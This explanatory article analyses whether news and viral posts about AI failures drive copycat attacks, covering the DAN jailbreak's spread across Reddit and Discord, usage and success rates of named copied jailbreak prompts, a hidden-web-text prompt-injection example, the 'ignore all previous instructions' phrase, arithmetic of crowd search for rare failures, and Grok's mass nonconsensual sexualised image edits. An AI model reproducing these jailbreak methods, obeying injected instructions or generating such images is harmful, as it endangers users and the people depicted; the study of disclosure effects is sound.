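# How public reporting of an AI failure changes the attacks that follow

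## What adversarial traffic is and what a news report could change about it

Companies that offer chatbots and image generators train them to refuse some requests and to keep to a set task, but users keep finding ways past those limits. Now and then a failure becomes public because a journalist reports it, a screenshot spreads on social media, or a research group publishes the method. The company usually repairs the fault, but by then many more people know that the system can fail, and some will want to try to make it fail. Researchers deciding when to publish need some idea of whether publicity brings more attacks, different attacks, or neither. So do companies deciding what to do with a product in the first hours after a story about it appears.

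Adversarial traffic is everything people send to an AI system to make it break its rules or fail visibly, whatever their motive. It includes requests from fraudsters, security researchers and people passing the time. Each request is an attempt, whether or not it works, and the success rate is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output. Copycat probing means attempts people make because they saw a report of someone else's success. A surge is a rise in attempts to well above the level expected without the report. Most of the difficulty in this subject is in estimating that level.

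### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. In a recent example, the news site Transformer had a long exchange with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and obtained an 11-page plan for a social media campaign to discourage Americans from voting (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*).

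In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that the operator meant as data, and the model reads the text as an instruction. Fortune (2025) described a web page with commands in text that human visitors cannot see. An AI agent browsing the page for a user may follow the commands and pass on the user's emails. This is possible because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) explained in its catalogue of attacks.

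People use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when users type the overriding instructions themselves, and Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term, complained that people keep using it to mean jailbreaking. The narrower sense is more useful for studying publicity because jailbreaks are far easier for readers to copy. Anyone who hears of a jailbreak can try it on the same chatbot within a minute, whereas copying a prompt injection requires putting text where somebody else's agent will find it. The hostile text then arrives in an innocent user's session, so a company that searches its logs for hostile users may miss it. At a guess, copycat probing consists mostly of jailbreaks and pranks.

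### Press coverage, viral posts and technical papers

Readers of a press story mainly learn that a weakness exists. Stokel-Walker's readers learned what the model produced and that it took a long conversation to get it. Pearl (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal investigation in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, and readers learn from the headline that other people have asked and that the chatbot answered. Such news can still help an attacker a little, because searching for a weakness is more attractive once somebody has shown that one exists.

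Viral posts work differently, because a screenshot often shows the prompt together with the result. In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, noticed that a California Chevrolet dealer's chat window ran on ChatGPT. He asked it for a piece of computer code, which it supplied. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), White's screenshots collected thousands of likes and reposts on Mastodon, somebody copied them to X within hours, and other users tried to get stranger results, including an offer to sell a car for $1. These users had a prompt they could copy. They also had an audience, since a funnier screenshot might go viral too. Wanting an audience has little to do with wanting the forbidden output, and it may explain why people spent hours on a car dealer's chatbot when ChatGPT would have written the code.

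Technical papers reach fewer readers but give them much more information, often including a tested method and its success rates. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a survey of the literature on attacking language models, counts 712 papers that mention jailbreaking and 192 that mention prompt injection. Most of these are unlikely to have reached the general public, but other people can simplify a paper's method and pass it on.

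Two of the four criteria in Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for grading jailbreaks help separate these effects. "Discoverability" measures how easily an attacker can obtain a technique. Any technique that is already public gets the full score, so a paper that prints its prompts raises this score to the maximum the day it appears. "Ease of weaponization" measures how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A news story that only describes the output may leave both scores roughly unchanged. Neither criterion measures how much people want to attempt an attack, which is probably what press coverage and viral posts change most.

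The channels overlap in practice. Newspapers reprint screenshots, and a research finding can become a political story. But the evidence for each channel is so different that we can infer little about newspapers from a result about viral posts.

### Attempts, success rates and harmful outputs

A simple identity shows where publicity could act:

harmful outputs = total requests × adversarial share × success rate

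Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of attempts, which publicity can increase. Publicity can also raise the success rate if readers receive a prompt that works, or lower it if the developer rushes out a fix.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 1% are adversarial. If 5% of those 1,000 attempts succeed, they produce 50 harmful outputs. A newspaper then reports the weakness. Ordinary use stays the same, but attempts rise to 14,000 a day, about 12% of a new total of 113,000 requests. The developer has by then repaired most of the fault, reducing the success rate to 0.5%. Harmful outputs still rise to 70 a day, because attempts grew fourteenfold and a tenfold reduction in the success rate can offset only a tenfold increase in attempts.

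| Invented case | Attempts | Success rate | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Report and fix | 14,000 | 0.5% | 70 |
| Fix without a report | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Report without a fix | 14,000 | 5% | 700 |

How bad the 70 looks depends on which row it is compared with. If the developer would have made the repair anyway after a private warning, the report raised harmful outputs from 5 a day to 70. If only public embarrassment could have produced the fix, the comparison is with 50, and the daily figure falls to 5 and stays there once the crowd loses interest. In that case, the report does good within a few days. Much of the argument about disclosure is about which of these assumptions is right, and it can't be resolved from the traffic figures alone.

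The success rate is also an average over everyone who tries, so it can fall even if the developer fixes nothing. Suppose the original 1,000 attempts still succeed 5% of the time and yield 50 harmful outputs, while 13,000 clumsy attempts by newcomers succeed about 0.15% of the time and add 20. The totals are again 14,000 attempts and 70 harmful outputs, with an overall success rate of 0.5%. A company that saw only those totals might wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

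Publicity might also change the kind of attack without changing the number, and test results suggest how much that could matter. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly through the chat, and on an average of 3.77% when the instructions were in emails, web pages or other material the model was processing. At those rates, 1,000 direct attacks would be expected to produce less than one failure, and 1,000 indirect attacks about 38. The percentages come from OpenAI's own test environments, where an automated attacker wrote the direct attacks, so they do not predict failure rates in live use, but they do show that a count of attempts means little without some idea of the kinds of attack it includes.

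Data from real use rarely provide a figure for every term in the identity. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) came close, with 2.2 million conversations from public collections. It classed a conversation as an attempted jailbreak when software scored the user's messages as toxic, and as a successful one when the replies scored as toxic too. About 110,000 conversations (5%) were attempts in this sense, and 36,288 of those, roughly a third, succeeded. The measure is crude because it would probably miss a politely worded request for bomb-making instructions and could count an exchange of obscenities that broke nobody's rules as a success. Some of the conversations also come from organised attack exercises at the hacker conference DEF CON.

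In the one large collection of conversations with dates over a long enough period, the toxicity of users' messages stayed about level, while the toxicity of the replies fell somewhat in June 2023 and mostly stayed down. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to model updates. Harmful outputs can therefore decline while people keep trying as before, and if a company publishes only the number of harmful outputs, readers can't tell whether anyone has stopped attacking. Creo and colleagues also found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, and they worry that academic papers may be the only source of truly new and complex attacks, which lay people could then copy. This is a conjecture, since their data don't show whether ordinary users took up methods from any paper.

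The figures for the car dealer's chatbot are fewer but more direct. Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, counted 3,000 attempts to make it say silly things, of which 99% failed, and hundreds of attempts to "hack" it, all of which failed. That leaves about 30 successes, a few of which spread widely online. Horwitz runs Fullpath, the company that built the chatbot, and had good reason to stress the failures, although Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often turned silly requests away. An earlier company statement, quoted in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, put the number of hacking attempts at more than 3,000 and said that the system had stopped them all. The two accounts seem to differ over what counts as an attempt or a success. The adversarial share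 of traffic can't be calculated, because Horwitz wrote of thousands of chats a day and the statement referred to tens of thousands of shoppers.

### The missing comparison

Suppose attempted attacks on a chatbot triple in the week after a newspaper story. To attribute the rise to the story, we would need to know how many attempts there would have been that week without it, which nobody can observe. Several other things also increase the count at about the same time.

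Product launches can also increase the number of attempted attacks. Security researchers began testing ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, soon after its release in October 2025, and Fortune reported several successful demonstrations. New products attract both attackers and journalists, so stories tend to appear when attempts would be rising anyway. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an extreme case. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers could bypass some of the model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. If attempts were high in July, the cause could be the news of the bypass or the return of a much-discussed model. Growth in usage has a similar effect over longer periods. If total requests double and the adversarial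 share stays the same, attempts double too.

A method may also have been circulating for months before a reporter hears of it. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. One Reddit forum about jailbreaking gained 12,800 members in six months. The earliest of the five most effective prompts had stayed online for more than 240 days. When a journalist describes such a prompt, many of the attempts that follow will come from people who already had it.

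Sometimes the news report is about the attack itself. According to The Autopian, the 3,000 attempts on the dealer's chatbot came before its story ran, so that story cannot have caused them. The order of events is harder to establish for Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016, and for Sydney, the persona of its Bing chatbot in 2023.

The number of recorded attempts also depends on detection. Companies count the attempts they notice, usually with a detector, a classifier that flags probable attempts in incoming requests or in the model's outputs. If a detector catches 40% of 1,000 attempts and its replacement catches 80%, the recorded number rises from 400 to 800 even though users behave exactly as before. A public failure is a common reason for replacing the detector. After the Amazon finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over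 99% of cases and also flags more harmless requests, so a count of flagged requests would have risen for both reasons. The "hundreds" of users in Pearl's article are subject to the same doubt, because they are people whom somebody detected or otherwise came to know about. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) noted that documented reports of AI incidents are increasing, which could likewise mean more incidents or more people recording them.

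Even so, the evidence that viral posts led to the attempts is fairly strong in the dealer's case. Car buyers do not normally ask for computer code, so the expected number of such requests was close to zero, and an automatic alert for unusual traffic on the site reached Horwitz the day after White's post. Several hundred dealers used Fullpath's chatbots and the screenshots named only one, so attempts there could in principle be compared with attempts elsewhere. If attempts had jumped only at that dealer, the posts would be the most likely explanation, but Horwitz did not break the figures down by dealer. The comparison would also have been imperfect, because The Autopian's reporter tried the famous chatbot and then asked another dealer's chatbot for a $1 car.

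Only the companies can make such comparisons properly, because they hold the logs, and they publish little from them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026 gives the number of government requests for user data and the number of child-safety reports (126,597), but not the number of jailbreak attempts. Its threat reports describe selected cases, so readers cannot tell from them whether the number of attackers grew. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. Developers disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release and what effects that use has. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from changes in which companies and questions the index covers.

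Outsiders therefore work mostly from indirect evidence. They have conversations that users agreed to share, prompts from forums, and outputs that appeared in public, such as the images that xAI's chatbot Grok edited on X. Occasionally a company also releases a figure like Horwitz's to defend its product.

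## How users copy and vary a published failure

The best-documented jailbreak is DAN, short for "do anything now", a prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character who had no rules. A college student who gave reporters only the name Walker posted it on Reddit in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. He told Business Insider that he got the idea while scrolling through the r/ChatGPT forum, where other users were making "evil" versions of the chatbot. He wanted to make a neutral one, so even the original DAN was a variation on failures that other people had already published.

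According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), Walker's post rose to the top of the forum, and other users copied the trick and built on it. Within days some found that it had stopped working. They suspected OpenAI had closed the loophole, but the company declined to comment on DAN. Users changed the wording until the trick worked again and posted the new versions as "DAN 2.0", "DAN 3.0" and so on. Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT Into Breaking Its Own Content* described the forum as "one big crowdsourced project" for getting ChatGPT to do things it shouldn't.

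DAN 5.0, the version that went viral, added a made-up penalty for refusing. In *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, Gorrell dated it to February 4, 2023 and credited it to a user called SessionGloomy. The earlier history is slightly unclear. Know Your Meme, a website that traces internet fads, credits the first DAN instructions to a user other than Walker and dates them to December 15. But Slashdot quoted an exchange of Walker's in which DAN gave the date as December 14.

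### How prompts move between forums

Few jailbreaks have a history like DAN's. Shen and colleagues' collection, which covers December 2022 to December 2023, gives a better idea of the usual case. In their data, 803 accounts shared the 1,405 jailbreak prompts, and 632 (about 79%) did so only once. At the other extreme, 28 accounts kept refining and posting prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. If those prompts were all different, 3.5% of the accounts supplied about 18% of the collection. The busiest account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and its owner soon moved on from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. These figures leave out people who copy a prompt without posting about it.

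Jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or on Discord, a chat service whose servers people join by invitation. On average, they reached websites that compile prompts 23 days later. From September 2023, those websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreak prompts in the collection. The websites are more convenient than forums for people who want to copy a jailbreak, because other users have already sorted the prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how users of one such website, JailbreakChat, voted prompts up or down, so the ones that worked rose to the top.

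Shen and colleagues found some Discord users asking others not to share prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. One family of prompts, called "Anarchy", took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, so a prompt's first public appearance can come months after people start using it. The requests also show that some committed users, who had more experience of publicity's effects than most people, expected it to hurt them. They may have been wrong, but their reason was presumably that a developer who sees a prompt can block it.

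Shen and colleagues grouped prompts by similarity of wording to identify variants, and found 131 groups. About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and these groups averaged two accounts and lasted 42 days on average. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread further because users pass them on. This is plausible, but groups with more prompts would tend to have more accounts and last longer even if their prompts were no more effective. It is safer to conclude that most published jailbreaks attract hardly any visible copying. Comparing wording also misses users who restate an idea in new words.

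Forums were still producing jailbreaks in 2025. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, collected 198 community-made attacks between January and May. Of these, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from the code-sharing site GitHub and the rest from security forums. They rewrote each attack in 71 ways and ran the rewritten versions on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of the runs succeeded. The models refused outright in 53% and gave partial or ambiguous answers in 45%.

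By comparison, the 55 forum prompts that Shen and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5 succeeded 69% of the time on average. The two tests differ, and some of the 71 rewrites, such as putting the text into code, may have ruined prompts that worked in their original form. Gasmi and colleagues also report success rates of 11% and 17% for a smaller batch of runs without explaining the gap. Still, the difference between the two tests is so large that a copied prompt was probably much less likely to work in 2025 than in 2023. Only about 17% of the rewriting methods succeeded more than 2% of the time on both companies' models, so a person who reads about a failure in one chatbot may have to work hard to reproduce it in another.

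### Copying in chat logs

Unlike forum posts, chat logs show what people type to a chatbot. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations collected and released. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. They found that many of the jailbreak prompts were exact copies of ones circulating online, and they counted how often people used the seven most prominent. They considered a use successful if either of two automatic filters flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic.

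| Copied prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.82% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.83% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.34% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.91% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.78% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.42% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.16% |

DAN had by far the most users and the lowest success rate. People tried it about four times each, and it produced roughly 370 flagged replies. Narotica had fewer than half as many users but produced about 2,400 flagged replies, because those users returned to it repeatedly. People may try a prompt because it is famous, but whether they keep using it probably depends on whether it gives them what they want. If this holds more widely, the number of people who try a publicised jailbreak is a poor predictor of the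 number of harmful outputs.

The success rates are not really comparable, however. Sexual content accounts for about 89% of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged, and judging by their names, several of the prompts in the table were written to produce sexual content. The filters flag the output when such a prompt works, but a successful DAN prompt may produce a politely worded answer to a forbidden question, which the filters would probably pass. DAN was also four months old when the logs began, so OpenAI had had time to train its models against it.

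Everyone in these logs had agreed to publication, which should put off people with something to hide. But the service required no account, which should attract people afraid of losing theirs. The logs don't show which effect is larger, so they give no reliable estimate of how common copying is among ordinary ChatGPT users. The user counts are also rough, because one person may have several internet addresses and an office may share one.

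An exact copy proves that the user got the text from somewhere, but not whether the source was a newspaper, Reddit or a Discord server. Zhao and colleagues attribute the copying to social media, which seems likely because newspapers seldom print a whole prompt. They do not say what share of all jailbreak attempts were copies, and a search for exact copies would miss slightly reworded prompts. Their totals are also undated, but the transcripts carry timestamps, so a researcher could plot a prompt's daily uses against its publication date, which would be one of the easier ways to measure copycat probing directly.

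### DAN on Reddit and in the press

The logs start two months too late to show what happened when the press discovered DAN, but the order of publication is fairly clear. SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0 on Reddit on February 4, and people were sharing it on Twitter the next day. On February 6 it appeared in the newsletter of The Grugq (2023), a writer on computer security. News coverage was circulating by February 9, and The Washington Post followed about a week later. Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT* noted that such role-play prompts had existed since at least December, and Neowin repeated a CNBC report that Reddit users had created DAN that month. Reddit users had therefore been trading and improving DAN for about seven weeks before the press covered it.

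The coverage also spread the text of the prompts. SessionGloomy had posted the prompt as an image, which readers would have had to type out. The Grugq found this annoying, ran the image through text-recognition software and published the result, so that others could copy it in seconds. The Washington Post printed the opening lines of Walker's original. That version had largely stopped working by then, so printing it probably didn't help anyone much, but it shows how easily a news report can end up publishing part of an attack.

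It is harder to say whether the coverage led more people to try DAN. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) counted five terms connected with jailbreaking in 56,409 posts from r/ChatGPT and 9,815 from r/OpenAI up to March 2023. DAN dominated on both forums. They give only totals for the whole period, so we can't compare the weeks before the coverage with the weeks after it.

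*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tracks the topics of 137,154 posts over time, using software to label them. In March 2023, the share of posts about jailbreak prompts peaked at 3.8%, and the share about DAN and similar characters peaked at 2.0%. We would expect a peak in the month after the press coverage if newspapers had sent new people to the forum, but also if DAN 5.0 had simply kept spreading or if people wanted to test GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14. The figures are monthly and the trend lines average over 30 days, so they cannot separate the effects of a Reddit post on February 4 from those of news stories on February 9.

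Shen and colleagues' dates are more suggestive of a link to the coverage, but the apparent spread in February could partly be an effect of how they searched. The earliest prompt of the DAN family in their data is from January 8, and variants began to appear on other forums on February 9, the week of the coverage. However, their collection contains no jailbreak prompts from r/ChatGPT before February, although Walker had posted there in December. They found prompts partly through the tags that users attach to posts, and users may only have begun tagging jailbreaks that month.

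DAN was on Reddit long before it was in the newspapers, and nobody has shown how much the newspapers added. A daily count of posts from January to March 2023 would help and could be made from existing Reddit archives. But it would measure only posts, and people post about what is new to them. Dai and colleagues found that by November 2025 the two shares had fallen to 0.4% and 0.3%, while complaints about censorship and content rules still made up 5.4% of posts, compared with 5.9% in January 2023. Users were evidently still annoyed by the restrictions. Some jailbreakers had probably moved to specialist forums, and the rest may no longer have thought a working jailbreak was worth posting about.

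### From one failure to its class

Most of the variation in DAN came from users rewording a prompt until it worked again. Readers can also treat a published failure as one example of a more general problem and look for others. This happened at the end of 2024, when users noticed that the name "David Mayer" made ChatGPT refuse to answer or simply stop. According to CCM's *Why Do Some Names Cause ChatGPT to Crash?* (2024), more people then investigated and found that "Brian Hood", "Jonathan Turley", "Jonathan Zittrain" and several other names had the same effect. OpenAI explained that one of its tools had flagged the names by mistake.

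Users could not have found the other names by repeating the first report word for word. They had to guess that there was a list and then who might be on it. Both guesses were fairly easy because a test took a few seconds and the result was unmistakable. Users also had theories about the cause, including deliberate censorship and the European "right to be forgotten", which could suggest names to try next.

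The episode is limited as evidence about attacks. Nobody counted the names people tried, so we can't know what share of them triggered the failure. People also didn't have to ask for anything forbidden, so many who would never attempt a jailbreak must have been happy to join in a puzzle. But the episode does show that fixing the published example can leave other failures of the same kind in place. On December 5, CCM reported that "David Mayer" was working again and that the other names were still blocked.

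Users can also try a published attack on new targets. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026), a study of jailbreaking on social media, describes people who reply to suspected bots with the phrase in its title, hoping that the bot will abandon its instructions and reveal itself. The study reproduces a widely shared screenshot in which this appears to expose an account spreading misinformation about the war in Ukraine. This is prompt injection in the narrow sense, because the bot's operator meant the replies as data, but it is as easy to copy as any jailbreak, since anyone can reply to a post. The screenshot is unverified, but a faked failure can presumably inspire as many attempts as a real one, so a surge in attempts is weak evidence that the published method works.

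### The arithmetic of crowd search

When many people vary a failure, even a very rare weakness is likely to turn up. Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of finding a new failure and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the outcome of another. One attempt misses with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that somebody finds a failure is then

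1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a failure, a developer's testers have a 9.5% chance of finding it in 10,000 attempts, while users who together make 500,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance.

| Attempts | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 500,000 | 99.3% | 39.3% |

For small p, the result depends almost entirely on the product of p and N. If a developer makes failures ten times rarer but the crowd grows fiftyfold, a 9.5% chance of a discovery still rises to 39.3%. Good information can therefore replace a large crowd. If a report tells readers which class of failure to search, and this raises their chance per attempt from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 readers have the same 63% chance as 100,000 people without that information. Press coverage probably works mainly by raising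 N, and a detailed technical account by raising p.

Identical copies break the assumption of independence. Suppose one prompt in every 1,000 works 1% of the time and the other 999 never work. The average chance per attempt is again 1 in 100,000, and if 500,000 people each pick their own prompt at random, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of them finds a failure. If all 500,000 instead use the same randomly chosen prompt, there is a 0.1% chance that the prompt can work, in which case somebody is practically certain to succeed. Otherwise everybody fails. The probability of a discovery therefore drops from 99.3% to 0.1%, although the number of attempts and the average chance per attempt are unchanged.

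People copy prompts that have already worked for someone else, so they reproduce a known failure and explore very little. The seven prompts in the WildChat table were used 9,845 times, but as a search for new weaknesses those uses were equivalent to far fewer independent attempts. They were equivalent to more than seven, because people attach different questions to the same prompt and a model's answers vary from one try to the next. If a surge consists mainly of copies, the developer should expect many more instances of one failure and can do most of the repair by blocking one prompt. A surge of variations is more likely to uncover new weaknesses.

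Dependence between attempts can also help the crowd. Users of r/ChatGPT could see which versions of DAN had failed and start from the latest one that worked. Later attempts were therefore better informed than early ones, and the formula, which gives every attempt the same chance of success, p, would understate what users could find. A developer who repairs faults during the search lowers p. Because p can change in both directions, the formula is best treated as a rough guide to scale.

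In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each request its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, rather than assuming that all requests are equally likely to produce it. One could estimate each probability by sending the request many times and counting the failures. For requests with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which reduces to the simpler formula when the probabilities are all equal. The researchers found that this chance can be high even if no single request is likely to cause a failure.

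The paper focuses on the most effective of the n requests and how much more effective it becomes as n grows. It reports that the negative logarithm of that request's success probability shrinks as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm by about the same fraction. To take invented figures, suppose the best of 1,000 requests works once in 10,000 tries and the best of 10,000 works once in 1,000. The negative logarithm (base 10) has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of three quarters. After the next tenfold increase it should be 2.25, and after another about 1.7, so the best of 100,000 requests would work about 0.6% of the time and the best of a million about 2%. A larger crowd is more likely to find a failure, and the best prompt it finds will also work more often. This matters for copying because users have little reason to share a prompt that works once in 10,000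 tries.

To test this, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the pattern to the ten most effective requests in a small sample and forecast the worst case in a much larger one. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a wide margin, but a developer who saw no failures in 900 requests would otherwise assume there would be none in 90,000. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but only a proxy for useful instructions. In a smaller test with real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted three times out of four whether the best request would work more than half the time.

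All these forecasts assume that later requests differ from earlier ones only in number. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to what they see. A news story that only brings in more people with similar ideas might roughly fit the assumption, but a story that shows a method does not, because people start sending kinds of requests that were rare or absent in the developer's sample. A forecast made before publication would then probably be too low, though the developer could make a new one from the first few hundred of the new requests.

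## Measured surges: Grok's image edits and Google's AI Overviews

In one case, outsiders could count what a chatbot produced before and after a failure became widely known. Elon Musk's company xAI owns the social network X and runs its chatbot Grok there through a public account. Users can reply to a photo on X and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the altered picture as a public reply. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, huge numbers of users asked Grok to undress people in photos, mostly women who had not agreed to it.

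*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European research group AI Forensics, notes that simple requests to Grok worked and that users did not have to get around any safeguard. Anyone could therefore learn the method in seconds, and each successful request showed it to everyone who saw the replies.

### From the first requests to Musk's posts

The weakness was at least seven months old. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 article in which 404 Media reported, in the headline, that Grok would undress women in public on X. There seem to be no counts of Grok's images from that spring, so we can't tell whether the article led anyone to try it.

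The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for the start of the winter wave. The first recent request it found that had worked was from December 17. According to a Garbage Day analysis cited in *Live Coverage* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), between December 20 and 22 a growing number of users got Grok to produce scantily clad images and then asked for transparent clothes. The Quint saw requests increase on December 27, when one user was making them under many different people's posts, and found hundreds by December 30.

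Some of the first images were consensual. Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025), a review by a company that sells detection software, traces the trend to adult-content creators who had Grok sexualise their own pictures for marketing. Almost immediately, other users asked Grok to do the same to pictures of women who had not consented.

On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Interest "exploded" that day, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an article for The New York Times. They used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8,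 when X restricted the feature to paying users. The daily averages are

311,762 / 9 ≈ 35,000

4,400,000 / 9 ≈ 489,000

and the second is about 14 times the first.

### How many images were sexualised

These totals include every image the account posted. To estimate the sexualised share, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from January 1 to 7. One model identified images containing women and the other identified sexual images, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. This assumes that images from December 31 and January 8, which they did not analyse, were similar to those from the week in between.

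The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period, December 29 to January 8. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to a total of 4.6 million images gives about 3 million. Sampling error alone would move this estimate by only about 30,000 in either direction. CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated a total of 23,000. That estimate is less certain because it rests on so few cases, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

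The 1.8 million and 3 million figures differ mostly because of their definitions. CCDH included men and children, and it counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's bikini picture would qualify. eNCA's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* noted that CCDH did not say how many of the images were made without the subject's consent.

Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, examined the images Grok posted over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The next five largest websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

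| Estimate | Period | Images counted | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | December 31 | Nonconsensual and sexualised | about 60 |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised, of women | about 8,300 |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised, of anyone | about 11,400 |
| Oh | January 5 to 6 | Suggestive or nudifying | about 6,700 |

The hundredfold difference between the first and last rows, a week apart, may not reflect a real rise of that size. Copyleaks got its figure by browsing the photo tab of Grok's account and counting about one clear case a minute, and nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of images a day that way. Oh's count also looks low. According to The Star's reprint of the Bloomberg article, Oh put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%. At that share, Oh's count implies a total of about 190,000 images a day, well below the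 Times average of 489,000. Either Oh's collection missed more than half of the images or that day was unusually quiet.

The figures have also changed in retelling. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, gave Oh's 6,700 as the number for the whole day. In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner published findings from an investigation of X and xAI. Bryant's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* quotes statistics from those findings, but they are the same outside estimates, so they don't independently confirm the numbers.

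### What the fourteenfold rise measures

The Times series counts images, not attempts, so a higher success rate could also have raised it. According to a CNN report that Indicator cites, the wave followed a meeting at which Musk complained about restrictions on Grok's image and video generation. If xAI loosened those restrictions in late December, Grok could have produced more images without receiving more requests. This can't be the whole explanation, though. To account for a fourteenfold rise, the success rate would have to have been 7% or less beforehand, even if every request succeeded afterwards. Grok was also producing other kinds of images, and most of those requests had presumably been working all along.

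Direct observations of requests are less complete. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis during a ten-minute period on January 2. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, together about 27% of the attempts. At the average rate in the Times data, Grok posted about 3,400 images of all kinds every ten minutes, so Reuters probably saw only a small part of the traffic. Most of the requests it found had disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

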